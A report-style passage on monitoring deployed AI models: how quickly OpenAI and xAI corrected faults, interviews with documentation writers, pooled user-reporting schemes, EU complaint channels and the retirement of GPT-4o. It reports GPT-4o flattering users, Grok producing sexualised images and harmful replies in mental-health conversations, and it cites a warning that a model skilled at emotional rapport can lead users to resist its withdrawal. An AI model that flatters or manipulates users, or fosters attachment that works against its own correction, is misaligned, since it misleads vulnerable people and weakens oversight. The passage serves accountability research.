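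The ban is narrower than X's January promise in one respect, because it probably doesn't cover images of adults in bikinis, which show neither intimate parts nor a sexual act. Much of what AI Forensics counted as "minimal attire" might therefore remain lawful under this rule, so repeating that count would be a poor test of compliance.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule and would rather see regulators enforce the Digital Services Act vigorously. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that the law had lacked certainty until now. The UK's experience supports McNamara, because Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation and that it could pursue only X, the platform that carried the images. The EU ban applies directly to companies that offer image generators, including those behind small apps with no social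 network attached. But the Commission has already spent ten months investigating X under an existing law, and a second law will not by itself make it work faster.

According to the European Commission, the AI Office enforces the ban when one company provides both the system and the underlying model, and when a system is part of a very large platform. Grok on X meets both conditions, so the AI Office is clearly responsible for it. National authorities deal with most other apps, and 81 members of the European Parliament have warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lack a proper framework for enforcement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

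### Detection and correction times

The time each company needed depended partly on what it had to change. xAI disabled Grok's public replies within 16 hours in July 2025. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt about three days after the update began and took another day or two to restore the old version. OpenAI's mental-health update, which required retraining, came 38 days after the Raine lawsuit. The delay was months longer if counted from the conversations in the lawsuit.

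The Grok images are an exception to this pattern, because most of X's delay seems to have come from reluctance to act. X could have blocked the edits within hours or days by adding a filter or switching off the feature, but it announced a general restriction only on 14 January, at least 20 days after the images began to spread. It was not waiting for evidence, since the images were public and journalists were asking about them.

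In most of these cases, outsiders exposed the fault or added to the pressure to fix it. Companies' own monitoring may work better than this suggests, because the public rarely hears about faults that staff catch early. Suppose a company has 100 faults, fixes 90 quietly within a day, and takes 20 days to fix the ten that become public. The public cases alone would give an average of 20 days, but the average for all 100 is under three. Public cases also leave out faults that nobody has noticed, which may have gone uncorrected for years. So public cases cannot show how often deployed models cause harm, how quickly companies usually respond, or whether one company is more careful than another.

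Most of the evidence about causes also comes from the companies. Outsiders cannot check whether a rogue employee altered Grok's prompt in May 2025, or how much the thumbs-up signal contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. The companies' accounts are most useful for showing how a safeguard can fail, such as when an A/B test rewards the same thing as training.

| Question | GPT-4o flattery | Grok's prompts | ChatGPT and mental health | Grok's images |
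|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggered the change? | User complaints and internal signals | Public outcry over Grok's replies and, in February, its prompt | OpenAI's own research; a lawsuit added pressure | Public outcry and regulators' investigations |
| Who noticed? | Some testers before release, then users | Users in February and May; users and xAI in July | Families, clinicians and OpenAI | Users, journalists and outside researchers |
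| How long did correction take? | 3 days to the first fix, about 5 to full rollback | 16 hours in July; roughly a day in May | 38 days from the lawsuit | At least 20 days to a general restriction, with doubts about whether it worked |
| What did the company alter? | System prompt, then the whole model version | System prompt and the code that feeds it | Model weights, routing and product features | Access limits, filters and blocks by country |
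| Which document did it revise? | None at once; it promised fuller release notes | It published the system prompts | Model Spec and system card | None known; lawmakers changed the AI Act |
| Did anyone measure the fix? | Not the rollback; OpenAI later measured GPT-5 | No published measurement | Yes, by OpenAI and clinicians working with it | No published measurement; Ofcom planned an audit |

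## Reports from users, deployers and documentation writers

The faults in GPT-4o and Grok became known partly because thousands of people complained in public. To find problems that attract less attention, researchers interview the people who write model documentation, test how readers use it, and propose ways to pool individual complaints. Users' reports can also show what people who relied on the old version of a model lose when it is updated.

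### The people who write model documentation

For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers in the US and EU who document generative models on sites such as Hugging Face. The interviews lasted 30 to 65 minutes, and nine developers also let the team analyse their documents.

Older studies of models built for a single task, by Heger and colleagues and by Chang and Custis, found that staff generally knew what to document but lacked clear guidelines, time and support from managers. The developers in the newer study were often unsure what they could measure. One said he would document whatever was easiest to quantify, which meant reliability but not toxicity or bias. Another tested his model for demographic bias because the test was easy to run, but not for hallucinations, because he rarely saw companies report them.

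Incentives also discouraged openness. One developer asked why anyone would want to share a model's weaknesses. Another said their startup was prioritizing efficiency, which it could market, over checks for false statements. Some developers left out details of their training data because it included copyrighted material. Two developers whose teams had put effort into sections on bias and limitations got little response from users, who often skip the documentation and ask for advice on the chat service Discord instead.

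Developers also disagreed about who was responsible for dealing with bias. Some left it to the makers of the original model or dataset, and others expected whoever deployed the model to test for it. A deployer could easily find that nobody had tested the model. Documentation was more thorough where the organisation supplied specialists. At one company, an ethics team tried to provoke offensive answers from the model and helped document the risks.

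Seventeen interviews can reveal reasons for poor documentation, but not how common those reasons are. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 17 developers would have about a 17% chance (0.9¹⁷) of missing a problem that affects one developer in ten. Only two of the developers had built a foundation model, so the findings may not apply to the large teams that write system cards at OpenAI or Anthropic.

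*TechOps* (2025) tested documentation templates for the EU AI Act with users and reports that many were unaware of the act's documentation requirements, especially those without a legal background. Others needed help describing a model without revealing trade secrets.

### How readers use risk information

*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 450,000 model cards on Hugging Face. Only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those repeated text from other cards. The team built a tool that drafts a fuller risk report from existing cards and records of real incidents, then tested whether it helped readers.

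In the first test, 50 developers assessed a model for use in hiring, and 74% preferred the new report to an ordinary card. On a five-point scale, they rated the report 4.08 and the card 3.08 for explaining how to reduce risks. The report was not significantly better on relevance to the task.

In the second test, which was closer to a real decision, the team asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two models from short descriptions. They then read about the risks and could change their minds. After reading ordinary cards, 76% of developers and 62% of designers switched models. After reading the new reports, 82% and 70% did. Developers and designers also explained their choices better after reading the new reports.

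These high rates show that risk information can affect a choice, but they probably overstate its influence at work. The team deliberately paired models of similar quality, and participants lost nothing by switching. All participants, whichever report they received, also read about a real incident before their final choice, and the incident alone may have changed some minds. The team also paid participants to read the material, which a busy engineer might never read.

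Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading about the risks. This may be healthy, because someone choosing a subtitling model has good reason to hesitate after learning that one such model generated violent language during pauses in speech.

### Pooling individual reports

Many similar reports about the same system suggest a fault rather than a one-off error. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose that people affected by a named system report specific experiences to an administrator, who pools the reports and tests them for patterns. A strong enough pattern would lead to action, such as an investigation or a rollback.

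Dai and colleagues' main model is the US system for reporting vaccine side effects. Officials look for side effects reported more often than expected, and later analysis of the reports helped show that heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination mainly affected younger men. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from patterns in those complaints.

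They also know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed 13 organisations and found that providers prioritised feedback about security risks over feedback about broader safety concerns.

#### A worked example

Suppose a million people use the invented pharmacy chain's assistant in a month, and the chain asks them to report any advice that contradicts their prescriptions.

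| Group | Users | Reports | Reports per 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| People taking blood thinners | 20,000 | 30 | 15 |
| Everyone else | 980,000 | 245 | 2.5 |

When the chain divides each group's reports by its number of users, people taking blood thinners report at six times the rate of other users. They sent only 11% of the reports, so a reviewer who only counted reports might set theirs aside. If all users were equally likely to file a report, the group would have sent about 5.5 reports, and chance alone would almost never produce the 30 it sent.

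The gap does not prove that the assistant gives this group worse advice. A group's report rate is *h* × *q*, where *h* is the share of users who receive bad advice and *q* is the share of those users who report it. If people on blood thinners are twice as likely as others to report bad advice, they are three times as likely to receive it. If they are six times as likely to report it, they are no more likely than others to receive it. The chain could decide in advance how large a difference in *q* is plausible, and investigate only when the gap exceeds it. Dai and colleagues describe an earlier method for detecting discrimination that relies on such an assumption.

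False reports distort the rates of small groups more than those of large ones. Suppose one person with several accounts had sent 20 of the 30 reports. The ten genuine ones would give a rate of 5 per 10,000, only twice that of other users, and a modest difference in willingness to report could explain that. Twenty false reports from the larger group would raise its rate only from 2.5 to 2.7. The chain could ask for transcripts and check a sample against its own records, which an outside organisation usually could not do.

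Frequent testing can also produce false alarms. If the chain tested each week's new reports at the usual 5% significance level, a system with no fault would still have a 93% chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year. Statisticians have developed sequential tests that limit this risk.

As with voluntary near-miss reporting, the number of reports does not show how common a problem is. If only one affected patient in 20 files a report, 30 reports represent 600 patients.

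#### Who should run it

The pharmacy chain is well placed to run such a system because it knows how many people use its assistant and which medicines they take. Outside groups can rarely calculate reliable rates of reported problems because providers publish so little about usage. A provider could fix a fault immediately, but it could also ignore the reports or keep them secret. Independent projects can apply public pressure, but many depend on grants, and some have closed.

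Pooling reports would help most with harms that do not spread well on social media. Dai and colleagues point out that people shared examples of GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 partly because they were funny or shocking. At about the same time, Reddit users described relatives and partners developing "spiritual delusions" after long conversations with ChatGPT, but these accounts did not get as quick a response. The delusions were also a harder problem to fix, so publicity may explain only part of the difference.

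### Official channels in the EU

The EU's AI Office runs three reporting channels. It opened one, a whistleblower tool, in November 2025 and the other two around the time enforcement began in August 2026.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly | No |
| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on another company's model | The model provider's duties under Articles 53 to 55 | No |
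| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Breaches involving general-purpose models, or AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Yes |

The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* leaves out many of the cases in which users might want it. It excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, so a user can't use it to report a provider for neglecting its monitoring duties. A patient misled by the pharmacy chain's assistant would normally have to go to a national authority, because the chain built the assistant on another company's model. The AI Office can forward such a complaint if the patient agrees. Even a complaint about the provider's own app must allege a breach of the act, and bad advice about a missed dose is not necessarily a breach.

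The pharmacy chain has a stronger position because it could use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to complain that the provider had failed to supply required documentation. It would have to identify itself and give reasons, which could deter a small company that depends on that provider. Once the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, deployers of those systems will also have to report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

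*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can all use the whistleblower tool. They can answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without revealing who they are. These insiders may know about a fault that no user could identify. But legal protection against retaliation applies only from 2 August 2026, about eight months after the tool opened, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*.

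### Independent reporting beyond the largest models

New York's RAISE Act, like California's law, covers models based largely on how much computation was used to train them. In their October 2026 memo, Matias and Zhang argue that training computation is a poor guide to the risks of AI agents, and prefer to consider an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They point out that hundreds of thousands of agent tools were circulating by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments.

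They want reports from the whole supply chain, since developers of open-weight models cannot monitor use themselves. They also call for common standards for incident reports and later investigations, infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, and strong rules on conflicts of interest. They propose the last two because they think the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

Independent reports would fill a gap in the monitoring of open models, and they could warn other deployers about a specific failure. They would be hard to turn into failure rates, because a download count does not show how many people use a model and two deployers may have altered it in different ways. To compare the safety of two open models, an administrator would also need to know each model's exact version, how each deployer had set it up and how many people used it.

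### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Within days, after protests, it restored GPT-4o for paying users. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model again on 13 February. Users had 15 days' notice, much less than API customers normally get. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

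GPT-4o stayed in the API, but this did not fully preserve the version ChatGPT users knew. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew the alias for that version on 17 February without releasing a matching snapshot. The latest fixed snapshot dates from November 2024.

OpenAI gave two main reasons. Newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had asked for, and it wanted to concentrate on the models that most people used, since only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure is less decisive than it looks, because OpenAI does not say whether it includes free users, who could not choose GPT-4o, and 0.1% of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had in October 2025 would be 800,000 people.

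#### What users objected to

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described dependence on it for work or other tasks. One user called it a partner in a creative business and said its removal without notice was a serious blow. Posts that described the change as forced or imposed were more than three times as likely as others to demand rights or a say in the decision. Only 31 posts used such language, so this result is tentative.

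Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that made a specific demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain or take responsibility for its decisions, 42% for continued access, and 12% for a fairer transition. Only 1% called for compensation or another specific remedy. The figures for demands are provisional because Wu used a language model to classify the posts and had so far checked only its coding of users' reasons against a person's judgement, on 200 posts.

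The studies are evidence of why users objected, but they can't show what share did, because people who preferred GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. A few people also wrote many of the posts. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, about four each on average, and Wu's came from 6,270, about ten each.

#### Continuity and known faults

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes the protest as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost ability. It cites a researcher's warning that such attachment is a safety concern because a model good at emotional rapport can lead users to resist its withdrawal.

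A model's popularity does not prove that it is safe. OpenAI had already rolled back one GPT-4o update because it made the model too flattering, and clinicians later found fewer undesired replies from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in serious mental-health conversations. The users most attached to GPT-4o might also have been the most exposed to its faults. But these risks do not resolve the concerns of people who had built their work around the model, and withdrawing it abruptly could itself hurt someone who relied on it for support.

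OpenAI did not mention safety as a reason in its notice, and it kept selling access to GPT-4o through the API. A provider can give several months' notice when it retires a model because few people use it, but it should act faster and say why if the model is hurting people.

A provider can also limit the harm while keeping the model available. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Users kept GPT-4o for most other uses, but attached users could lose it in the conversations where they may have valued it most. In Wu's study, about 21% of the posts that made demands opposed this kind of switching or other changes to the model's settings and safeguards.
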